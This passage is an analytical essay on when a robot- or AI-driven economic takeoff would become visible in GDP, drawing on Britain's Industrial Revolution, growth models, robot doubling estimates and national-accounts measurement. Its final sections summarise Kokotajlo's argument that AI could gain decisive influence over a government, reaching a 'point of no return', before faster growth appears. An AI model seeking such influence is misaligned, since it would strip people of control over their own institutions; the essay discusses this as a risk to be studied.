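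Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%, since 2^0.55 is 1.46, and the next doubling takes about a third less time. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If this pattern continued, the next three doublings would take 13, 9 and 6 years, and the whole infinite series of doublings would take about 41 years, so output would become infinite around 2060.

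Roodman's full model gives a median date of 2047 for output becoming infinite. The date is this early partly because the fitted curve implies faster growth than the world has had since 1960. Although Roodman does not expect infinite output, he takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than its steady growth over the past two centuries suggests, and could collapse as well as explode.

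The model fits the Industrial Revolution poorly. In a post for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that funds work on AI risk, Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700 and simulated what might follow. Actual world output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. In separate simulations for 1870 and 1913, actual output was also above the 90th percentile, while in those for dates since 1990 it was low. The nineteenth century therefore looks like a break even to someone who already expected growth to accelerate. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) reports that the period is almost perfectly on trend, but calls its own analysis "very crude".

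### How much can the early data show?

Both models depend on estimates of how many people were alive thousands of years ago. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel looked into where those estimates came from. He was testing the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. In Roodman's equation, that means B equals 1.

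Garfinkel found very little support for the claim that growth had accelerated over a long period. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all came from one speculative paragraph in an older book. The better-grounded datasets were, if anything, slightly at odds with the claim. Growth clearly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he thought a one-off transition explained that rise at least as well as a long acceleration did.

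The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied by projecting growth rates backward. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same rate over the 10,000 years before AD 1 would have multiplied it about 13,000 times. That is far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up at some point before 1700. But if population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a hundredfold rise over the earlier period, which is quite possible. The evidence for early acceleration therefore depends on the population in AD 1, and Roodman's error range for that figure is plus or minus 75%.

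Christiano accepted that the early figures were too noisy to show whether growth accelerated continuously or moved through three separate modes. He still preferred continuous acceleration because it has fewer parameters and because he thought it fitted the data since 1500 much better.

Garfinkel also supports his case for separate phases by comparing countries. If a larger population produces more inventions and so faster growth, China should have industrialized first, since it had roughly thirty times as many people as Britain. North and South Korea have also grown at very different rates for reasons unrelated to their size. He thinks some barrier, such as reliance on plants and animals for energy, may have held back every country until Britain got past it. The comparison with China is a serious objection to explaining industrialization by population alone, but a weaker objection to Roodman's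 model, which covers the whole world and does not predict where growth would speed up.

Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, because growth does not have to rise in proportion to output. With any B above zero, growth still accelerates and output becomes infinite at some date.

He is right about the mathematics, but the population figures before 1700 still can't distinguish steady growth from nearly as much acceleration as Roodman found. Garfinkel's own regression on those figures gave a range for B of about −0.2 to 0.5, which rules out Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero and reaches almost to Roodman's 0.55.

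Roodman also accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, though he noted that Hanson's episodes lead to an equally dramatic forecast. Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, similarly wrote in *A note on historical economic growth* that separate growth modes would somewhat weaken the case for explosive growth this century but not refute it.

### What a slow British start means for each model

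Hanson's growth modes are distinct, but they do not have to start suddenly. In the simple sum of these modes, the one that doubles every 58 years already makes up about a fifth of world output in 1600 and raises world growth from 0.08% to about 0.3% a year. That is compatible with productivity growth that began around 1600 and then rose gradually. The British record weakens the idea that the next transition must be abrupt, since Hanson's flexible version has one sharp transition and one very smooth one.

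Roodman's model implies that growth rises gradually, which is hard to reconcile with a distinct onset. In the model, trend growth never stays the same for long, so there are no growth regimes whose start could be dated. English productivity, which was flat before 1600, therefore fits the model badly. A sharp break also fits badly. In Crafts and Mills's figures, Britain's growth rate rose 3.4-fold at 1781. In the model, a rise that large requires output to grow about ninefold, which would take about 370 years at the earlier British rate of 0.6% a year. Neither mismatch refutes the model, because England was a small part of the world economy and could draw on ideas from elsewhere.

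A third possibility, which Philippon (2023) argues for in *Additive Growth*, is that TFP rises by a roughly constant amount each year rather than by a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains one point a year, it grows 1% at first but only 0.5% by the time it reaches 200. Philippon finds that the yearly gain stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The first two dates are close to the breaks in GDP per head that Crafts and Mills find in 1663 and 1822.

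Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, again favour this additive model and find that professional forecasts are in line with it. If they are right, a falling percentage growth rate does not mean that a regime has ended, and a steady one is a mild acceleration, so any rule that compares percentages would misclassify both.

### Four rules applied to Britain

**Growth above 30% a year** is the threshold Tom Davidson used in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy on whether AI could plausibly make world output grow that fast by 2100. That rate is about eight times the average between 2000 and 2019, and would double output in under three years.

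Britain never came close to meeting this rule, so anyone applying it to the past would conclude that the Industrial Revolution had not happened. Trend growth of total GDP peaked at about 2.4% a year in the mid-nineteenth century, and even cotton output grew less than 8% a year between 1760 and 1800.

In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Christiano proposed a testable distinction between gradual and sudden AI takeoffs. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff therefore requires growth averaging about 19% a year for four years.

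The rule can't classify Britain's takeoff as it stands, because neither doubling occurred there, but it can be rescaled by keeping the four-to-one ratio between the doubling times. After 1781, output doubled in 34 years, so the slower doubling may take up to 136 years. Before then, output was doubling about every 116 years, so Britain counts as a slow takeoff, provided that rate had lasted long enough. The rule classifies the shape of a takeoff and was not meant to date its start.

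**A several-fold rise in growth.** This rule has no agreed threshold, but it is the natural one for comparing economies that grow at different speeds. Using Crafts and Mills's estimates, it gives:

| Series and break | Growth before | Growth after | Rise | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, 1663 | 0.03% | 0.84% | About 30-fold | Over 2,000 years, then 82 |
| Total GDP, 1781 | 0.60% | 2.04% | 3.4-fold | 116 years, then 34 |
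| GDP per head, 1822 | 0.27% | 1.03% | 3.8-fold | About 255 years, then 67 |

The ratio rule picks out both modern breaks, but it picks out 1663 far more strongly, even though that burst of growth faded after 44 years. The 1663 ratio is huge only because earlier growth was close to zero, and a small error in that figure changes the ratio enormously. The rule works better today because the starting rate is well above zero. A proportional rise as large as Britain's at the 1781 break would take world growth from its 2000–2019 average of 3.7% to about 12.5% a year, less than half of Davidson's threshold.

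**An impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution.** In 2016 Karnofsky defined "transformative AI" roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or greater than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to spend on AI risk, and the definition let it discuss the size of the effects without specifying what the AI could do.

A rule that requires AI's impact to be comparable to the Industrial Revolution's can't be tested on Britain, which meets it by definition. The rule also sets no numerical threshold. On Deane and Cole's figures, a comparable event would double income per head in seventy years, while on Crafts's it would raise income by only a quarter. AI Impacts suggests that understanding that period better would make such comparisons more precise. But most of the Industrial Revolution's effects came after 1830, so an observer who waited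 to see whether AI's impact was comparable might wait for generations.

### False starts

The surge after 1663 was not unusual. Jack Goldstone's 2002 article "Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History" uses the word "efflorescence" for periods in which population, trade and income rise together, often suddenly, before growth levels off. One of his main examples is the Dutch Golden Age of the seventeenth century, and he also includes medieval Europe and Qing China. He argued that such episodes were fairly common, and that Britain was exceptional because its growth continued.

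Goldstone's examples suggest that a lasting regime is hard to recognize from its early years. Kuznets's population test rules out the English surge after 1663, but it does not rule out the Dutch surge that had already misled Smith, because Dutch population and income were both rising.

A rule can screen out temporary surges by requiring faster growth to last for a set number of years, but it can't confirm a new regime until those years have passed. To reject the 1663 surge, the rule would have needed to require at least 45 years of faster growth. With a 45-year requirement, it would not have confirmed the 1781 break until 1826 or the 1822 break until 1867, even with perfect annual figures.

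A little probability shows what determines the wait. Assume that lasting regimes never end, and that a false start is equally likely to end in any year, with an average length of F years. Each year that growth stays high then makes a lasting regime more likely:

odds of a lasting regime after T years = starting odds × e^(T/F)

Suppose one surge in ten is lasting, so the starting odds are 1 to 9. To be 90% confident that a surge is lasting, an observer needs odds of 9 to 1, which is 81 times higher. The wait is F × ln 81, or about 4.4F, where F is the average length of a false start. That is 193 years if false starts last 44 years on average, or 13 years if they are three-year investment booms. An observer who began with even odds would need half as long.

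Thirteen years might be acceptable for an ordinary change in productivity growth. In a robot-driven takeoff, a robot stock that doubled every two years would grow almost a hundredfold in that time.

A high threshold, such as 30% a year, avoids much of this wait because world output has never grown nearly that fast, even in a false start. But growth may take a long time to reach that level. In the simple form of Roodman's equation, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1/(B × growth rate). By the time growth reaches 30% a year, output is about 36 times larger than when growth was at its 2000–2019 rate, and only seven years remain. A threshold of 12.5% would leave about fifteen years, but recoveries and booms would set off more false alarms.

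Hanson's model leaves even less time to recognize a new regime. In his illustration, a new mode raises world growth by less than 0.4% of its previous rate in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. The 6% increase would turn growth of 3.0% into 3.2%, a change nobody could distinguish from ordinary noise. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years.

Hanson suggests looking within the economy for activities that already grow at the rate the whole economy will later reach. His example is scientific journals, whose number has doubled about every 15 years since around 1750, when world output took about a century to double. He warns that such activities almost always slow down once the size of the economy limits them. An observer in 1800 could have seen fifty years of this growth in journals, but could not have inferred from the count alone that world output would one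 day grow as fast.

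## When robots building robots would show up in GDP

Robot production could become the kind of fast-growing activity Hanson suggested watching. How soon it would affect GDP depends mainly on its initial size and how fast it doubles. The effect would take about half a century to appear at the recent pace, but only a few years at the pace some researchers expect from automated factories.

### How fast robots might multiply

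Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought divides the expansion into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, who wear cameras and microphones so that it can coach them and coordinate large projects. Forethought guesses that better individual work would double physical output, better-run firms would triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs would double it again, which it rounds to a tenfold gain. In the second stage, robots and automated factories replace the human workers and build more of themselves. In the third, nanotechnology takes over the building, using very small machines that take less time to make. Rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days, so Forethought thinks robot doubling times might eventually fall that far.

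If the tenfold gain from AI-directed labour is real, it would show up in GDP before self-building robots did. Spread over twenty years, it would make physical output grow 12% a year. But tenfold looks like a high guess, for two reasons. Top firms are more productive partly because they hire good people, so the gains from better workers and better firms probably overlap. Top firms also own good equipment, which AI coaching can't supply.

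The number of robots in the world most recently doubled over six years, growing about 12% a year. Forethought estimated the doubling time under fully automated production in two ways, and both gave about a year.

One estimate compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, US manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment (the source note has "billions", evidently a slip). If all that output were new buildings and equipment, the stock would double in about two years (5.4/2.6). This calculation leaves out human labour, which accounts for very roughly half of the costs, but it also leaves out that automated factories could run day and night, which Forethought expects to matter more. Forethought then divides the doubling time by two to four because AI would run the factories better, and gets a year or less.

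The other estimate is based on how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times the hours and was twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so at a price of $100,000 it would cover its cost in five months. But that price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory. If the robot stock doubled yearly, a factory whose cost is normally spread over ten years would have to pay for itself in one, and building new factories within weeks would be far more expensive. These corrections raise the estimate to one or two years. Forethought then assumes that AI replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is now part of a robot's cost, which lowers the estimate to about a year.

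Neither calculation is based on a machine that has actually reproduced itself. The second has a further problem, because millions of robots doing manual work would lower the price of that work, so later robots would take longer to pay for themselves. Forethought calls the note rough and gives this method less weight. The note's estimate also changes from "on the order of a year" in the main text to "a few years" at the end of the appendix. One year is probably best read as the fast end of the range.

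Some critics think the estimates are too fast, because robots need metals and energy, whose prices would jump as demand rose. A solar panel takes roughly a year to generate the energy used in making another, so a system running on today's panels could not double much faster than that. Forethought replies that substitution and better mining have always overcome such shortages, though it lists resources as a subject for further research. Other critics think the estimates are too slow, because a superintelligent AI might design machines that reproduce faster than any organism.

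AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* argues for a similar expansion without assuming any new technology beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human mental work. It argues that the supply of workers has always limited physical production, since nobody can manufacture workers however cheap machines become. That explains why removing the limit would matter a great deal, but it doesn't show whether doubling would take one year or five.

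### From a small sector to the whole economy

A fast-growing sector adds to GDP growth according to its size:

extra GDP growth = robot sector's share of GDP × (its growth − growth of everything else)

Suppose robot production starts at 0.1% of GDP and everything else grows 2% a year. If robot output doubles every year, it grows 98 percentage points faster than the rest of the economy, so at first it adds 0.001 × 98, or about 0.1 points, to GDP growth. To add one point, its share of GDP must reach 1.02%. Robot output grows by a factor of 2/1.02, or 1.96, each year relative to the rest of the economy, so this takes about 3.5 years. Adding ten points requires a share of 10.2%, which takes about seven years. If robot output instead doubles every six years, it grows only 12.2% a year and must reach 9.8% of GDP to add one point, which takes 49 years.

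A starting share of 0.1% is generous for humanoid robots alone. World output is a little over $100 trillion a year, so 0.1% is about $100 billion. Forethought counts fewer than 100,000 humanoids ever made, at a price of very roughly $100,000 each. Even if manufacturers had made all of them in one year, they would have been worth under $10 billion, or 0.01% of world output. Including industrial robot arms would raise the figure somewhat.

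| Robot doubling time | Years to add 1 point, from 0.1% | Years to add 10 points, from 0.1% | Years to add 1 point, from 0.01% | Years to add 10 points, from 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six years | 49 | 111 | 73 | 135 |
| Three years | 18 | 31 | 29 | 42 |
| One year | 3.5 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| One year, with falling prices | 5.3 | 11 | 10.5 | 16 |

When robots double yearly, a starting share ten times smaller delays each stage of the takeoff by less than four years. The extra growth would also soon become large enough to detect. The formula for detecting a change in trend implies that a steady one-point rise in US productivity growth takes about nine years to confirm, but the extra growth from robots would rise from one point to ten in about 3.5 years. GDP data would probably confirm the takeoff about five years after the start, when the extra growth passed three points, or twice the typical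 annual surprise. Robot output would have grown about 35-fold by then.

Existing factories could also switch to making robots, which would immediately raise the starting share. But a car plant that starts making robots makes fewer cars, so the switch itself adds little to GDP.

The last row of the table allows for falling prices. Forethought cites an estimate that output must double about three times for costs to halve across the whole economy. If robots followed that pattern while doubling yearly, their price would fall 21% a year, and spending on them would grow 59% a year instead of 100%. Their share of GDP would then rise more slowly, moving the one-point date from 3.5 to 5.3 years. If the weights were fixed at the first year's prices, the date would stay at 3.5 years, for the same reason that cotton counts for more at early prices.

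Cheaper robots may also be quicker to build. In Forethought's model, halving the cost of robots doubles their growth rate, so a stock that at first doubles in a year soon doubles in six months. This acceleration brings the one-point date forward to a little under two years, which more than cancels the effect of lower prices. The 5.3-year figure applies if robots get cheaper but something else, such as the time it takes to build factories, keeps the doubling time at a year.

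### What the national accounts would record

GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports. A robot that a firm buys and uses for several years counts as investment, so GDP would include robots that only build other robots, even if consumption had not yet risen. GDP would also include robots that replace worn-out ones, so if robots were short-lived, it would count more new robots than were added to the total stock.

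National accounts count the robots a firm builds for its own factories as investment, even though the firm doesn't sell them. Statisticians value them at the market price of similar robots or, if there is no such market, at what they cost to make. Valuing them at cost could hide progress. If a firm learned to make the same robot for half the money, the recorded value of each robot would halve, and real output would appear to fall unless a price index reflected the saving. This problem would be worst in firms that made the largest share of their own machines.

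GDP can also mismeasure robot production that crosses national borders. An imported robot adds nothing to the buying country's GDP, because the accounts add it as investment and subtract it as an import. Epoch AI reported in August 2026 that US GDP growth had been underestimated by about 0.3 percentage points because the statistics miss most of the income that Nvidia generates in the United States. Nvidia designs AI chips and has other companies make them. The gap could reach 2 percentage points by 2028, more than the change in productivity growth that forecasters took years to accept in the 1990s. The statistics might also miss income generated by a robot designer that used contract manufacturers abroad.

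To measure real output, statisticians also have to adjust prices for quality. If a new robot costs the same as last year's and does twice the work, a full adjustment counts it as two robots. These adjustments can be large. In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) estimate that the US AI sector was worth about $250 billion in 2025 and that its quality-adjusted output was growing about 2,600% a year. Data centres expanded and chips improved, but better algorithms contributed most to that growth. *Is GDP failing to capture AI* (Conversable Economist, 2026) explains that GDP starts from the dollars spent on computing, while each dollar buys more computing as chips become more efficient.

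At $250 billion, the AI sector is about 0.8% of US GDP. With its weight fixed at 0.8%, growth of 2,600% would add more than 20 percentage points to US growth, but if statisticians updated the weight continuously, it would add less than three. Neither figure can be added to GDP growth without adjustment, because firms use much of this AI to make other things that GDP already counts. When a sector grows this fast, the choice of index formula can affect measured growth more than the state of the rest of the economy does. Korinek and McKelvey want statistical agencies to start publishing separate "satellite" accounts for AI alongside GDP.

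*GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell 2026) argues that even well-measured GDP can fail to track prosperity. In its example, food output grows 5% a year until someone invents string quartets, whose output grows 1%. The invention makes people better off, but they already have plenty of food, so their spending shifts toward quartets and GDP growth falls toward 1%. Trammell concludes that self-replicating robots could bring an explosion in prosperity without one in GDP, or the reverse. This objection seems less serious for the early years, when firms would be investing heavily in robots and the robot sector's share of GDP would be rising. It matters more later, once robot-made goods are cheap and people spend mostly on whatever is still scarce.

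### Jobs that people still do

Every date in the table assumes that total spending on robots keeps rising as their number grows. If doubling the supply of robots cut their price by more than half, total spending on them would fall, and the sector's share of GDP would shrink even as its output grew.

This can happen when robots need people to complete the work. The growth economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call the tasks that hold back the rest "weak links". Suppose production needs ten equally important tasks, combined by one version of their formula:

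output = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂ + … + 1/Y₁₀)

Each Y is the amount of one task that gets done. If all ten are at 100, output is 10. If machines make one task unlimited, output rises only to 11.1. If they make nine unlimited, output reaches 100, but it can't rise further until machines also take over the tenth task, because people still do it at the old pace.

Jones and Tonetti found support for this in American data since 1950. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks they do, so most of the gain comes from moving tasks to machines. They calculate that 87% of the growth in TFP up to 2023 would not have happened if no further tasks had moved after 1950. They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when machines took over each task, a step they call "heroic", and they warn that their numbers may change.

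They then simulated the future. If AI continues past patterns, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and nobody would see a takeoff in the GDP figures. If the whole economy instead improves as fast as the computer industry has, incomes become infinite around 2060, which is still much slower than you would expect from Forethought's numbers.

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links explain most of the gap between economists' forecasts and those of AI researchers. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, reports that growth in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario reaches 13% a year by 2040, but expects automation to come sooner than they assume and so raise growth to at least 30% by then. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, bottlenecks matter, but fast enough automation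 of new tasks can offset them. The article adds that if the feedback is only just strong enough for explosive growth, the effect on output may take many decades to appear.

For robots, the location of the weak links matters a great deal. To reproduce, robots need to do every task in their own supply chain, from mining to final assembly, but they don't need to cut hair or teach children. If the remaining human tasks were all outside that supply chain, the robot stock could keep doubling while GDP growth stayed fairly ordinary. A single human task inside the chain, such as repairing mining equipment, would slow the growth of the robot stock.

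### Looking for AI-driven growth in 2026

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus proposed tests for whether information technology was about to sharply raise growth, and concluded that it was not. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now updates twelve indicators every month, three of them from Nordhaus's later list. For most of them, the lab fits a trend to data from 1997 to 2019, simulates how the series might have moved had it stayed around its 2010 level, and compares recent figures with the simulations. A reading in the top 5% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of a transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence.

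On July 1, 2026, two indicators showed strong evidence of transformation, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" overall. Growth in output, labour productivity and TFP were all neutral. If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, chance would produce about 0.6 strong readings and 1.8 mild ones, so the actual count is somewhat higher than expected. But the two strong readings, for capital's share of income and for the share of software and research in business assets, continue upward trends from before the AI boom. The lab compares them with 2010, so such trends can produce a strong rating just by continuing.

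One indicator particularly suited to self-building robots is the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital instead of workers, counted across the whole supply chain. If a robot sells for $100,000, and wages at the robot maker, its suppliers and their suppliers add up to $40,000, capital's share is 60%. If robots did all the work of making robots, the share would be 100%, which the lab treats as a complete self-replication loop. The share can rise while the sector is still too small to affect GDP, but unusually high profits during a shortage would also raise it, so it could give false alarms. In electronics manufacturing, the share is flat or slightly falling.

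So far, AI has shown up in GDP largely as investment, as a robot boom would at first. Estevao (2026), in *AI Can Lift Global Growth*, reports that US investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* cites an estimate by the Harvard economist Jason Furman that such investment accounted for roughly 90% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Spending on this scale shows that firms expect AI to pay off, but it is weak evidence that it will.

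Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, was more optimistic. In February 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that US productivity had grown about 2.7% in 2025, compared with 1.4% a year over the previous decade, and that the economy was moving from investing in AI to a "harvest phase". He added that confirming the shift would take several more periods of growth. Five months later, his lab's tracker still showed no break in labour productivity.

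Import AI's *AI oversight is difficult* describes most economic data as unremarkable, but says everyone in the field feels the economy cannot stay normal given what AI can do. They may be right about the technology but, as with Colquhoun and cotton, that is weak evidence about national growth.

### Would GDP move too late to be useful?

Kokotajlo (2020), in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, argues that if people wait for GDP growth to speed up, they could miss the chance to act before a "point of no return", when they lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI. Advances in AI would cause both this loss and faster growth, but the two require different AI abilities and follow after different delays, so faster growth may not come first.

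He gives several reasons why it might come second. To speed up the world economy, AI would have to be cheaper than human workers in many jobs, whereas a single system costing a million dollars a day could be enough to gain decisive influence over a government. New products need factories, which take years to build, while Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival states might also keep their best AI off the market. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, makes the related point that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since someone using AI to hack the financial system needs to break only one link.

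Kokotajlo's historical example is European conquest. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, yet world output still seemed to be on its old trend. One reader of *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* replied that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population had grown 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and 0.39% between 1500 and 1700. Kokotajlo accepted that the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had thought. The English productivity estimates also support the reader's point, since they date the onset of growth to about 1600. But nobody in 1700 had either set of figures, so the example still shows how much can happen before anyone can measure faster growth.

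Paul Christiano was not persuaded by the main argument and, according to Kokotajlo, still expects growth to speed up first, because firms can develop AI products much faster than earlier technologies and put them to use before much better versions arrive. Matthew Barnett, another commenter, instead pointed out that the costs of adopting new technologies can slow growth at first. Critics also argued that AI can be useful in far more ways than it can be catastrophic, so some growth should come first. Kokotajlo answered that once AI had automated, say, 30% of human tasks, it might already be able to cause a point of no return.

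Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as faster growth. Kokotajlo means at least 9% a year. If robot output doubles yearly from 0.1% of GDP, total growth reaches 9% only after about six and a half years, when robot output has grown almost ninetyfold. A threshold of three percentage points of extra growth would be reached more than a year earlier. Neither would be early enough for decisions about who controls the first automated factories. Kokotajlo thought the market value of leading AI companies was a better guide than GDP. For robots, counts of factories and machines would be more direct, but rapid doubling in those counts would not be enough to show a takeoff, since solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years at times without setting one off.

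### How far Britain is a guide

The biggest difference from Britain is the size of the change. British growth per head rose by less than one percentage point in 1822, while robots that doubled every year could add ten points within a decade, enough to stand out in a single annual figure. But if robots kept doubling every six years, the extra growth would take more than eight years to rise from one point to two, and the onset could be nearly as hard to date as Britain's.

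The lag in recognizing a takeoff would also be considerably shorter, because GDP figures come out quarterly and people are already watching them for a change. But people who expect a takeoff are likely to announce one too soon.

A small starting share would delay recognition of a robot-driven takeoff, as it did in the Industrial Revolution. Cotton can serve as a test of the calculation. In 1783 it made up nearly 2% of industrial output, or perhaps 0.6% of the whole economy. If it had kept growing 7.6% a year while everything else grew 1%, by about 1837 it would have been 15% of the economy and added a full percentage point to national growth. In fact, cotton, iron and steam together were still less than a quarter of manufacturing in the 1840s. Cotton cloth became much cheaper, and its output could not keep growing as fast. The dates in the robot table could be too early for the same reasons.

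Better statistics would not end disagreement over which measure to use either. The economist Diane Coyle, writing in the Jamaica Gleaner (2025), calls GDP at best a lagging indicator of structural change, citing steam and electricity. In Britain's case, just switching between total output and output per head moves the start of the Industrial Revolution by 41 years. If robots doubled yearly and spending on them kept rising, the choice of measure might move the start of the takeoff by only a few years, since the robot count, investment and GDP would all be climbing steeply within a decade. But if robots multiplied while tasks that still needed people held GDP back, people could agree on every figure and still disagree about whether a new growth regime had begun.
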